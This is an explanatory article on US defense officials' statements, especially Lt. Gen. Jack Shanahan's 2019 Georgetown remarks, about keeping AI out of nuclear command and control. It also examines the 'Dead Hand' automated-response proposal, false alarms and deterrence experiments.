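# US defense officials' statements on keeping AI out of nuclear command, 2019–2021

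## Nuclear command and the Pentagon's AI office in 2019

Between 2019 and 2021, several senior US defense officials said publicly that artificial intelligence should not make the decision to use nuclear weapons, or at least that they would hesitate to involve it in that decision. One was Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, an Air Force officer who ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Pentagon office responsible for speeding up the military's adoption of AI. In September 2019 he told an audience at Georgetown University that nobody favored AI in the Defense Department more than he did, but that he would pause before using it in nuclear command and control. Breaking Defense reported the talk under the title *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019), which was blunter than his remark. The scope of the remark depends on what "nuclear command and control" covers, and its practical effect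 depends on what his office could decide.

### Command and control, and the machinery behind it

US doctrine distinguishes two terms that people often confuse. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear weapon operations, including the decision to use the weapons. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is what the president exercises that authority through: satellites, radars, command posts, radio links, procedures and trained people. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, calls NC2 the "ways" and NC3 the "means". NC3 includes as many as 160 separate systems, according to Larsen (2019) in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*. Much of that equipment is far removed from the president's decision, so the US could keep AI out of the decision and still use it in dozens of other places.

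The Pentagon divides the work into five functions. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, lists them under NC3, while Shanahan lists them under NC2. The five are the same either way:

- Force management means assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces. Servicing a missile so that it stays ready is an example.
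- Planning means writing and revising plans for using the weapons, such as the prepared strike options that travel with the president.
- Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information about forces, possible targets and world events. A satellite that detects a missile launch contributes to this.
- Decision-making covers the assessment and consultation that come before any use of the weapons, such as an emergency call between the president and senior commanders.
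- Force direction means carrying out the decision, for example by sending a launch crew its order, or an order to stop.

Launch authorization, the decision and order to use the weapons, is a small part of this list. Taken literally, a ban on AI in nuclear command and control would also forbid a program that predicts when a missile part will wear out. Probably no one meant to forbid that, and Shanahan's own office was building a similar program for helicopters.

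The system also has to meet two conflicting demands, which Larsen calls the "always-never" criteria. A legitimate order must always get through, even after a nuclear attack on the United States, and an accidental or unauthorized launch must never happen. A machine that could launch by itself would help meet the first demand, since it would still work if the leadership were dead, but it would risk violating the second.

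### One warning, from satellite to launch crew

If a long-range missile takes off from Russia, an infrared satellite detects the heat of its engines within minutes, and ground radars then track it through the middle of its flight, according to *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026). The Department of Defense looks for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, because something that fools one kind of sensor might not fool the other. Staff combine the readings with intelligence. Automated displays show the event, and people confirm it by voice with the sensor sites. The commander of North American Aerospace Defense Command, the joint US-Canadian warning command, then judges whether the attack is real.

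The president, the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other advisers now join an emergency conference. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2018), written for members of Congress, describes the next steps. The head of Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear forces, explains the options for a response. The president can choose a prepared plan from the "football", a case that an aide always carries nearby, or ask STRATCOM for an alternative if there is time. The president then proves his identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit" and sends the order to the Pentagon and STRATCOM. Crews in missile silos, bombers and submarines receive it as an emergency action message. The research service quotes Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, as saying that land-based missiles would fire in two minutes and submarines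 in 15, and that nobody could reverse the order.

All of this has to fit into the missile's flight time if the president wants to respond before it lands, which is around 30 minutes from Russian territory and perhaps half that from a submarine near the US coast. Analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information and decide. This is the hardest case, though. A president can also wait, because bombers can take off early and submarines may survive an attack, and Shanahan points out that in some crises leaders would have days or weeks. Waiting can prevent a response to a false alarm. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States received false warnings of nuclear attack several times during the Cold War, and a president who had launched missiles in response to one of them within the 30 minutes would have started a nuclear war.

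Software could enter at almost any point in this sequence. *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture* (Falcone 2019), a Navy lieutenant's master's thesis, proposed using image-recognition software at the sensor stage to catch false alarms before they caused a crisis. Later in the sequence, a program could merge sensor data with intelligence reports, or draft response options for the STRATCOM commander to present. These are forms of decision support, meaning software that gathers, sorts or interprets information for a person who then decides. The Department of Defense already included "advance decision support technology" in its plans for modernizing NC3, without specifying AI. In the most extreme case, a program would issue the launch order itself.

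Decision support leaves the president's authority intact but can still strongly influence the decision. A president with 10 minutes to decide has little to go on besides the assessment and options that other people and their software have prepared.

### Who was responsible for what

Only the president can authorize the use of US nuclear weapons, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2020) state in their doctrine for nuclear operations. He does not need the agreement of Congress or his military advisers, and neither can overrule him. In 2016, Gen. John Hyten told senators at his confirmation hearing to lead STRATCOM that his job would be to give advice and that the president had the authority to order a launch.

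Responsibility for NC3 systems was scattered. The Air Force had been the lead authority for about 70 percent of them and had added new ones as needs arose, which left what Larsen calls a "spaghetti bowl". Most of the equipment was still analog, with designs older than the personal computer. In July 2018 the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs made the STRATCOM commander the lead for the whole NC3 enterprise, responsible for its operations, requirements and the engineering that connects its systems. The under secretary of defense for acquisition oversaw the programs, and the Air Force and Navy continued to supply most of the equipment and crews. Anyone who wanted to put AI into the new system, or keep it out, would have had to work with these officials and services.

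The JAIC was not among them. Patrick Shanahan, then deputy defense secretary and a different man from the general, ordered its creation in June 2018 to speed up the adoption of AI across the department. General Shanahan (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee that March, said that the center would coordinate all of the department's AI projects above $15 million a year, but would not control how the military services ran or funded theirs. A month earlier, FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019) had reported that the JAIC must vet projects above that threshold first, which sounds closer to a veto than what he described. His testimony mentions no exemption for nuclear systems, so a large AI project within NC3 would presumably have come to the JAIC for coordination, but that role would not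 have allowed the center to stop it.

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was small, with just over 60 government employees by the end of August 2019, according to its *Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan Media Briefing on AI-Related Initiatives* (2019). They were working on maintenance forecasts for H-60 helicopters, wildfires and floods, network security, information operations and office automation. The biggest project for the next fiscal year, "AI for maneuver and fires", would bring the center closer to combat, with work on targeting and on command and control across the services. Nuclear weapons are not on this list of projects. Breaking Defense reported that the JAIC was "not involved" in modernizing nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Those are the reporter's words, not a quotation from Shanahan, but they fit the projects he described to Congress and the press.

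So Shanahan could keep his own center out of nuclear command and control and argue that others should be careful, but he could not bind STRATCOM. He did have some familiarity with its work. His official U.S. Air Force biography, *Lieutenant General John N.T. "Jack" Shanahan*, describes a career that began in 1984 and took him from the back seat of fighter aircraft to senior intelligence posts. From 2009 to 2011 he commanded a wing at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, where STRATCOM has its headquarters, and his decorations include a medal for nuclear deterrence operations.

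Shanahan's knowledge of AI was more recent. From April 2017 he led Project Maven, the Pentagon's first large attempt to use modern AI in the field. The Department of Defense's founding memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), gave the team the narrow first task of developing software to find and classify objects in drone video, so that analysts would have less footage to watch. Shanahan told reporters that he had been JAIC director since January 2019, although the Air Force dates the appointment to December 2018. He retired in 2020.

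### What "AI" meant

In its February 2019 AI strategy summary, the Department of Defense defined AI as "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". Allen (2020) notes in *Understanding AI Technology*, a guide for defense officials with a foreword by Shanahan, that this definition includes aircraft autopilots, missile guidance and signal processing, all of which the military had used for decades. Allen, who was the JAIC's head of strategy, calls these handcrafted systems, in which people write rules of the form "if given x input, then provide y output" and the machine follows them.

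In machine learning, by contrast, people supply examples, often with labels, and a training algorithm finds rules that fit them. With enough pictures of trucks, nobody has to describe what a truck looks like from above. Project Maven used machine learning, and Allen observes that people who claim to be using AI most likely mean machine learning. Officials in 2019 were mostly talking about learning systems for single, narrow tasks. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) reported that experts generally thought human-level AI was many decades away. ChatGPT, which Shanahan discusses in his 2025 article, did not yet exist.

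Nuclear warning already relied on the older kind of automation. Computers processed sensor signals and drove the displays that warning crews watched. Some of this was arguably AI under the department's own broad definition, but officials who wanted to keep AI out of nuclear command are unlikely to have meant removing it. The open question was about learning systems. Engineers can trace a false alarm in a handcrafted system to the rule that produced it and rewrite that rule, but a learned model's fault may lie in its training examples. Allen warns that training data has to match real operating conditions very closely. There is no data from real nuclear attacks on the United States, so developers would have to rely on tests, simulations and other countries' missile launches, which might not resemble a real attack.

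### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually described human control over such systems in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene.

Breaking Defense reported in 2019 that "human on the loop" had replaced "in the loop" as the Pentagon's standard term for AI and weapons, partly because some domains, such as cyber defense, move too fast to wait for a person. It added that humans would always make the final decision to use lethal force. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the supervisor has enough time to step in, and a nuclear launch might allow only a few minutes.

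The existing procedure for nuclear weapons is stricter than either term suggests. The launch order starts with the president, rather than with a machine's proposal that he approves or vetoes. Under an "on the loop" procedure, missiles would launch unless someone stopped them. But a president who ordered a strike because software had mistaken a harmless rocket for an incoming missile would still be "in the loop", because the terms describe only who sets off the final action, not how that person came to believe that an attack was under way.

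## The proposal for an automated nuclear response, August 2019

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, published on August 16, 2019, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that the United States might need an AI system that could answer a nuclear attack with responses the president had approved beforehand. A dead hand is a system that would launch, or help launch, a nuclear response if leaders could not give the order. Shanahan responded to the article at Georgetown the following month.

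Adam Lowther taught deterrence and nuclear command in courses for the Air Force, and Curtis McGiffin, a retired Air Force colonel, was an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology. Both knew the subject, but neither had a say over nuclear policy, and they gave their own views in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine. *America Needs a Dead Hand* also appeared on the website of Air University, the Air Force's education branch. This gave it a military readership but doesn't amount to an endorsement.

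### Attack-time compression

Lowther and McGiffin base their case on what they call attack-time compression, in which new weapons leave leaders too little time to detect an attack, decide and give orders. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. Missiles cut that to about 30 minutes, or 15 if launched from a submarine, and the United States adapted with satellites, better radar and better communications. Lowther and McGiffin doubt that it can adapt the same way again. They quote an engineer at RAND, a research institute, as saying that a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch.

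Some weapons on their list are hard to detect rather than fast. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and take roundabout routes, so radar may miss them. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is launched on a long-range missile, then maneuvers through the atmosphere, which hides its target until the last seconds. The authors fear that an enemy would use cruise missiles first against the command system.

A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers roughly 550 kilometers in six minutes, so a ship or submarine would have to fire it from about that distance for the six-minute figure to hold. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that adversaries were still developing these missiles. Later in the article, they treat the six minutes of flight as six minutes for the president to decide, although detecting and confirming the attack would use up part of that time. In a six-minute attack, the president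 would have almost no time at all. That supports their case for choosing responses in advance, but it also means that faster displays and better briefings would hardly help.

Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, replied in *Whither Skynet?* (2019) that little had changed. He argued that Avangard is slower than an ordinary long-range missile over a long flight, which gives leaders more time. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Lowther and McGiffin also mention, could threaten ports and coastal cities but not STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from near the coast could reach Washington with little warning, but dozens of Soviet attack submarines could have fired missiles at the capital during the Cold War. O'Brien thinks Russia built the new weapons to get past American missile defenses, which is also how Vladimir Putin described them.

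He is right about flight times but does not mention that ground radar, which cannot see beyond the horizon, would detect a glide vehicle later than a ballistic warhead because the glide vehicle flies lower. Satellites would still detect the launch, so the president would learn of a possible attack as early as before but might have to wait longer for the second, independent source that the Department of Defense wants. The worst cases are still attacks from close range, a threat that has existed for decades. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* nevertheless repeated the argument in 2026, again citing Russian hypersonic weapons as evidence.

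### Four ways to respond

Lowther and McGiffin offer four options, three of which do not involve AI. The United States could build forces that absorb a surprise attack and respond afterward, for instance by putting missiles on roads and railways instead of in silos. That would mean accepting many American deaths and rewriting a modernization plan already priced at $494 billion over ten years. It could also adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent. They call this "antithetical to American values" but think it might be better than the destruction of American society. Or it could put adversaries under the same time pressure by placing missiles near their borders and coasts, in the hope that shared fear would lead to arms control. Lowther and McGiffin believe this is how the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles came about, but admit that it would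 fail if one power, such as China, refused to take part.

The remaining option is a command system based on AI. Under the proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. Software would then detect an attack, match it to one of the approved responses and send the order. The president would keep the legal authority, but would use it based on a written description of an attack, perhaps years before a real one.

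The article gives different accounts of how much the software would do on its own. In one passage, the system "itself would determine the response" from its assessment of the incoming weapons. In another, the authors say AI is best suited to helping people detect an attack and pick the planned option that fits. As an example of how such a system might work, they cite a research program at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. They would use the program's methods to combine the events of an attack into a picture that software could act on.

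They also concede that a program can master the board game Go by playing it over and over, but nobody can learn nuclear war that way. They expect AI to relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree", describe its failures as numerous, and say that people should take seriously the experts who fear designers will lose control of it. They conclude that the choice among the options is "not our primary concern" and object instead that the existing modernization plan ignores the shrinking time to respond.

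The article is more tentative than its reputation suggests, but its title names only one of the options, and readers reasonably assumed the authors preferred it.

### How the Soviet system worked

The title refers to Perimeter, a Soviet system nicknamed Dead Hand that dates from the 1980s. Wired magazine described it in 2009, and Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) reproduces the main steps. Perimeter lay partly dormant until a high official switched it on in a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it found them, it checked whether the links to the leadership still worked. The authority to launch passed to people on duty in a bunker only if those links were dead.

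Accounts differ on how many people were involved, but in both a human took the last step. *Strangelove redux* (Field 2019), a report on the American proposal in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes three officers in the bunker who would fire small rockets that would cross the country and trigger the launch of the remaining missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarizing Wired, describes one man with a launch button.

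Lowther and McGiffin say Perimeter is believed to be still in operation, and cite Viktor Yesin, a retired Russian general who was chief of staff of the missile forces from 1994 to 1996. Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* relays the interview in which Yesin said Russia had modernized the system. Because he had retired, his statement is not official confirmation.

Their system could choose a response based on its own assessment of the incoming weapons, which they present as an advantage over Perimeter, a mere dead man's switch. But it could also act before anything had exploded and while the president was still alive. Perimeter needed both an apparent nuclear explosion and the loss of contact with Moscow, so a false radar detection of a missile would not have been enough to trigger it.

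Perimeter's builders apparently wanted to stop Soviet leaders from launching too early, according to two Russians familiar with the system, in a passage of the Wired article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who knew that retaliation would happen anyway could wait to see whether a warning was real. The American proposal borrows Perimeter's nickname, Dead Hand, but would speed up the response. Even the slower Soviet design carries risks. RAND lists a false indication of attack by Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war.

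### Whether the response has to be fast

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, made the simplest objection, telling Field that the United States can absorb some loss of warning time if it can always retaliate after a first strike. The country already has that ability because some of its missile submarines are always at sea.

Lowther answered his critics that October, without McGiffin, in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Lowther, 2019). He was as worried about the command system as about the weapons. He worried that the president might not manage to evaluate an attack and give an order before both the peacetime network and its hardened backup failed. This is a fair point. Surviving submarines deter an attack only if they can receive an order, so a secure second strike also requires a surviving leader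 and a working radio link.

The natural remedy is to protect the leaders and their communication links. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, backup infrastructure and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. He also mentions the letter of last resort, a British practice in which the prime minister leaves sealed instructions aboard each missile submarine. Like an automated response, the letter's instructions are chosen in advance, but a crew opens it only after concluding that the government is gone, and the crew can take its time deciding that.

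Speed matters more for missiles in silos, because an enemy knows where they are. In a 1968 history, Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and silo missiles, favored firing on warning in case Soviet submarines attacked the silos (National Security Archive, 2019). Presidents later had chances to drop this quick-reaction posture but kept it. Presidents have to hurry only if they want to use the silo missiles before they are lost, rather than rely on submarines to retaliate.

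Lowther and McGiffin also object to a second-strike policy because Americans would die in the first strike. That is true, but their AI system would also respond only after the enemy had launched, and an American missile fired in reply would not stop one already on its way. A faster response could save lives only if it destroyed weapons the enemy had not yet fired, or if the prospect of it deterred the attack. Their objection therefore applies almost equally to the automated system.

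The case for speed therefore rests mostly on silos and fragile communications. Lowther and McGiffin could reply that fixing these would take money and years, which is probably their best remaining argument, but an AI command system would not be quick or cheap to build either.

### False alarms

Even if the United States decides in advance how to respond to a particular attack, it must still determine whether an enemy has launched that attack, which is the question that matters in a false alarm.

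Real nuclear attacks are so rare that most alarms from even a very good warning system can be false. Suppose, for illustration, that a real attack has a one in 1,000 chance of happening in any year, and that a false alarm passes every automatic check once a century. Ten out of eleven such alarms would then be false. A president who switched the system on only in a severe crisis would improve these odds, because a real attack is more likely then. But O'Brien points out that sensor data is also least reliable in a crisis, because adversaries have reason to feed in misleading information and may attack the satellites and communication links. A warning system in wartime might therefore lack the complete and accurate information that a Go program always has about the board.

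The usual example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on September 26, 1983, when a satellite warning system reported five American missiles. The satellites had misread sunlight reflected off clouds. Petrov reported a malfunction. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre explained in War on the Rocks in 2024 that he found the number of missiles suspiciously low and that early-warning radars had not detected them. Engineers could easily have programmed the radar check as a rule, but the judgment that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles would have been harder to program unless someone had thought of it beforehand.

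The American procedure allows for such doubts. *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) describes how duty officers outside the main warning center had two sets of displays, one with data directly from some of the sensors and one with the center's analysis. If there was a sign of a threat, four centers held a conference call, a step that a fully automatic response would skip.

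Software that only advises can also weaken this check. Field describes a study in which pilots said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In simulations they trusted it anyway, and afterward told the researchers there had been other evidence. This tendency to defer to machines is called automation bias. Horowitz told Field that the danger is a future Petrov who "doesn't use his judgment", or no Petrov at all. He also saw a risk in the lack of real attacks to train on.

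Lowther replied that critics expect AI to be perfect when humans are not. He wrote that people make mistakes because of stress, bias and groupthink, and that the country had avoided nuclear miscalculations through layers of safeguards, which any AI would need too. He is right that human judgment is imperfect. But his point about layers suggests comparing software plus people with software alone, and the automatic version of the proposal removes the human layer.

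Four months before the dead hand article, Jaganath Sankaran, of the University of Texas at Austin, had proposed almost the reverse. In *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, Sankaran (2019) accepted that missile flight times could be as short as eight minutes, but thought AI would do little to speed up a warning system that was already highly automated. He proposed an algorithm to search for evidence that an alarm was false and present it to people who were frightened and short of time. Its role would resemble Petrov's, except that it could only advise. Developers could train it on past false alarms and sensor failures.

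Sankaran's program would have few past false alarms to learn from, and a new one might not resemble them. An enemy who knew about the algorithm might also try to make a real attack look like a glitch. But if the program wrongly dismissed a real attack, the president could lose the silo missiles and still retaliate from submarines, whereas the United States would start a nuclear war if an automatic launch system accepted a false alarm.

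### The 2024 version

In his October 2019 reply, Lowther complained that critics had turned the article into a straw man. He wrote that he and McGiffin had chosen a provocative title to draw readers to a neglected subject, and that AI was only one of the article's four options. He did not withdraw that option, and he predicted that competition with Russia and China might force the United States to adopt technologies that its leaders at the time had ruled out.

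*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) has little of the 2019 proposal's hedging and gives a much fuller design. It cites China's nuclear buildup and Russia's threats during its war in Ukraine. The added detail partly met a complaint from Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener, who also write on nuclear command, that the original wording was vague.

After an election, the new president would review a range of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. Staff would enter these choices into the system, which would have two modes. In manual mode, it would process warning data faster and, once an emergency conference began, show the president the previously chosen response that best fit the attack. In automatic mode, it would detect the attack, find the closest match and authorize the response itself. The president would switch to automatic mode during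 a crisis and tell the adversary.

The manual mode has advantages. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents don't take part in the military's regular nuclear exercises, so a president might face the decision for the first time during an actual attack. Working through scenarios calmly beforehand would help, and it wouldn't require AI. A president with only a few minutes to decide might simply accept whatever earlier choice appeared on the screen, but could also reject it.

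Lowther and McGiffin rely mainly on a set of algorithms with different designs to protect against error in both modes. If the algorithms produced different results, the system would call in a person. They compare this to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. The comparison works only if the algorithms fail for different reasons. Several programs trained on the same simulated attacks and given the same satellite data could easily make the same mistake, and no person would step in because the programs' results would match. Lowther and McGiffin would at least keep the existing requirement for two independent kinds of sensor.

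They also maintain that their design gives AI no decision-making authority, since the president has chosen every response. This is hard to accept for automatic mode. The software would still assess whether an attack was happening and which scenario it resembled, and those assessments would determine whether the missiles were launched.

### Whether automation makes a threat more believable

An automatic response might still be worth some risk if it made adversaries less likely to attack. *Out of the Loop* (2025) provides the best available evidence, from survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, who had criticized the 2019 proposal. In their theory, an adversary may not believe a nuclear threat because carrying it out against another nuclear power could be suicidal. Automating the response makes the threat more credible by removing the chance to back down, like throwing the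 steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

In the experiments, participants in the United Kingdom read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. They first read that Putin vaguely warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, and then that he threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO does so. In one version of the threat, Putin keeps the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically when Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence confirm that Russia has switched the system on. Members of the public read one version, while members of Parliament read both in random order.

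| Participants | Perceived chance of nuclear use, automated against human-controlled threat | Support for defying the threat | Perceived risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
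| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

The second public survey left out a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Without it, the effect on willingness to defy him was too uncertain to be conclusive, so the result depends somewhat on wording. Puzzlingly, the politicians were less willing to defy the machine even though they thought nuclear use about equally likely in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations, but the experiments don't provide enough evidence to choose between them: the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when there was nobody to bargain with, or an automated threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters.

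Making the threat explicit also affected the politicians' answers more than automating it did. On a seven-point scale, their average answer was 0.56 points closer to backing down under the automated threat than under the vague warning. An explicit threat under Putin's own control accounted for 0.39 points of that difference.

None of this tests the American proposal directly, because the scenario has an aggressor trying to keep what it has seized, which is where nuclear threats are hardest to believe. Lowther and McGiffin want to deter an attack on the United States itself. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that nuclear weapons already seem to do this well, so automation has less to add. Their results point more toward a different danger stressed in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), that a country like Russia could use an automated system to protect an invasion.

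The researchers also told participants that the Russian system existed and was running, whereas a real adversary would have to be convinced. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), the published version of the study, suggests that a government could stage a demonstration or make public and private statements, and that even some uncertainty might frighten the other side. An American president who announced a switch to automatic mode would also have to convince Russian leaders, who might well doubt that any president would give up control of the decision.

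## What Jack Shanahan said at Georgetown, September 2019

Shanahan spoke at the annual Kalaris Intelligence Conference at Georgetown on September 25, 2019, a little under six weeks after *America Needs a Dead Hand* came out. The conference that year dealt with AI and national security. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Real Minds Gather to Discuss Artificial Intelligence at the Kalaris Intelligence Conference* (2019) describes his session as an interview with Jason Matheny. Matheny directed the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a new think tank at the university and one of the event's two hosts. Shanahan was therefore probably answering questions when he talked about nuclear weapons, and he may not have planned his wording.

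CSET's page for the conference links to a recording of the livestream, and the event page of its co-host, the Center for Security Studies, links to a copy on YouTube. Neither page has a transcript. The quotations people use come from an article Sydney Freedberg wrote for Breaking Defense on the day of the conference.

Other reporters focused on different topics. Federal News Network's *GSA, DoD turn to each other for help to improve AI capabilities* (2019) used the session to report on a partnership between the JAIC and the General Services Administration, a federal agency that helps others modernize their technology. The Georgetown Voice's *Georgetown Research Centers Host AI Conference* (2019) focused on ethics and cooperation with universities. Neither the Voice nor Georgetown Security Studies Review mentions nuclear command. Of the seven press articles CSET lists about the conference,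 only Freedberg's has a nuclear headline.

The Voice provides a small check on Freedberg's accuracy, because both quote a sentence in which Shanahan compared the American approach to military AI with that of rival countries. Freedberg quotes him as not seeing the same approach "in Russia or China", while the student paper has "from Russia and China". The meaning is the same, but unless Shanahan said it twice, at least one reporter got a few words wrong, so an argument about what he meant shouldn't depend on a single small word.

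### Quotation, paraphrase and headline

Freedberg quotes Shanahan as saying that nobody is a stronger proponent of AI in the Defense Department, "but there is one area where I pause", which is nuclear command and control. Shanahan says he has read the dead hand article and that his "immediate answer" is "No. We do not." Later in Freedberg's article, Shanahan calls nuclear command "the ultimate human decision that needs to be made". He adds that "we have to be very careful", mentions "the immaturity of technology today" and asks for time to test.

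The article also contains Freedberg's paraphrase, a subheading and a headline, and these differ from the quotations in both subject and firmness.

| Wording | Source | Subject | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "one area where I pause" | Shanahan | Nuclear command and control | Hesitation |
| "No. We do not." | Shanahan | Whether America needs a dead hand | Flat rejection |
| "We have to be very careful" | Shanahan | Nuclear command and control | Caution |
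| "the last thing he would integrate AI with" | Freedberg's paraphrase | Nuclear launch controls | Strong, but ambiguous |
| "won't automate nuclear response" | Subheading | The JAIC's own plans | Firm |
| "No AI" | Headline | Nuclear command and control | Total |

The headline, "No AI For Nuclear Command & Control", combines the subject of the first quotation with the firmness of the second. It makes Shanahan sound categorical about nuclear command and control as a whole, when he was hesitant about that and categorical about a narrower subject. The subheading is closer to what he said, although it concerns only what his own office would do.

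Freedberg writes that generals in films such as WarGames hand over the launch controls first, whereas for Shanahan this would be the "last thing". The phrase usually means that a person would never do something, but next to "the first thing" it could also mean that Shanahan would do it after everything else. The rest of the article does describe AI being adopted in stages. The JAIC was starting with helicopter engines and natural disasters, would move on to intelligence analysis and targeting the following year, and expected AI to reach command posts before weapons.

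The longest nuclear quotation also has gaps. Freedberg put an ellipsis between "needs to be made" and "nuclear command and control", so it is unclear how Shanahan got from a decision to the name of a whole system. Only the recording can show whether the ellipsis marks missing words or just a pause. If the missing words were about the order to launch, his remark was narrower than it looks in print.

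Shanahan does not use the word "never" in the quoted nuclear sentences. He uses it elsewhere in the article, when he says AI might reduce civilian casualties but will never eliminate them. Freedberg writes that the decision to use lethal force will "always" remain in human hands, but that is his own summary of Pentagon plans and covers every kind of weapon.

Lowther and McGiffin had said that America needs a dead hand, and Shanahan replied that it does not. As quoted, he gave no reason. He might have thought the idea immoral, dangerous, or merely unnecessary for a country with missile submarines at sea. His reply also doesn't show what he thought of the milder version of their proposal, in which software would help people detect an attack and find the planned option that fits it.

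### His two reasons

One reason Shanahan gave for his wider caution was that the use of nuclear weapons is the ultimate human decision. If he meant that a person must be responsible for that decision, better software makes no difference. Even if a program judged warnings more accurately than any general, voters would not have elected it and no one could hold it to account.

People who care only about preventing mistaken launches might object that if a program made fewer mistakes, insisting on a human would lead to more deaths. This is a moral disagreement about whether responsibility matters apart from results, and test scores can't resolve it. Shanahan took a side without arguing for it, at least in the words Freedberg printed.

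His other reason, that the technology was immature "today", weakens as the technology improves. He also asked for "a lot of time to test and evaluate", which makes little sense unless he thought some tests could eventually succeed.

Shanahan held all military AI to a similar standard. While he still ran the JAIC, he said in an interview with West Point's Combating Terrorism Center that the department had no interest in "unsafe or insufficiently tested technology for mission-critical applications". Targeting software would have to meet that standard too, so immature technology alone can't explain why nuclear command was the "one area" where he paused. Either human responsibility or the damage from a single error set it apart.

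How soon the second reason stops applying depends on what counts as an adequate test. At Georgetown, Shanahan said that the JAIC would learn what a system could and couldn't do through experiments, modeling and simulation, and wargames. His example was a small drone that helps troops clear a cave. Soldiers can fly the drone through caves until they trust it, but nobody can stage a nuclear attack as an experiment, so testers would have to rely on simulations and wargames. In his 2025 article, Shanahan called these "crucial, yet insufficient".

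Georgetown Security Studies Review reports that in the same session Shanahan said finding, cleaning, labeling and combining data made up 80 percent of the challenge of training the department's models. His helicopter project could use data from real breakdowns, which happen regularly.

Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025) covers a public debate about using AI in nuclear command between Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group that wrote its policy on autonomous weapons, and Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official and congressional staffer. Mineiro argued that if the military trusts AI to analyze satellite images and intercepted messages, it should also use AI to help with nuclear decisions, because working out what is happening faster would give the president more time to think. She is right that time is valuable, but her argument assumes that software which does well on everyday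 intelligence will also do well on an attack unlike anything in its data.

Scharre rejected that assumption. He pointed out that self-driving cars have plenty of data from real roads and still sometimes drive into concrete barriers and parked fire trucks, while a warning program would have no data from nuclear war. He was especially worried that the program might work well for years in peacetime, leading people to stop checking it, and then fail in the first real crisis.

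Scharre also said that AI can't adapt to novel conditions. That claim is weaker now that models have become much better at unfamiliar problems. His point about evidence has held up better, because there is still no record of real nuclear attacks to check a more capable model against.

### Three readings and four uses

Shanahan's remark can be read in at least three ways. He may have meant that AI should stay out of NC3 entirely, as the headline suggests. He may have meant only that AI should not authorize a launch. Or he may have meant that AI should stay out until it passes adequate tests. The table below shows which of four possible uses each reading would have ruled out in 2019.

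| Use of AI | No AI anywhere in NC3 | No AI in launch authorization | No AI until it passes tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusing warning data | Yes | No | Yes, for now |
| Drafting strike options | Yes | No | Yes, for now |
| Authorizing a launch | Yes | Yes | Yes, for now |
| Relaying orders | Yes | No | Yes, for now |

"For now" could last a very different amount of time in each row.

A ban limited to launch authorization would permit a program that combines warning data and shows commanders an estimate of how likely it is that an attack is under way, even if the president relied heavily on that estimate.

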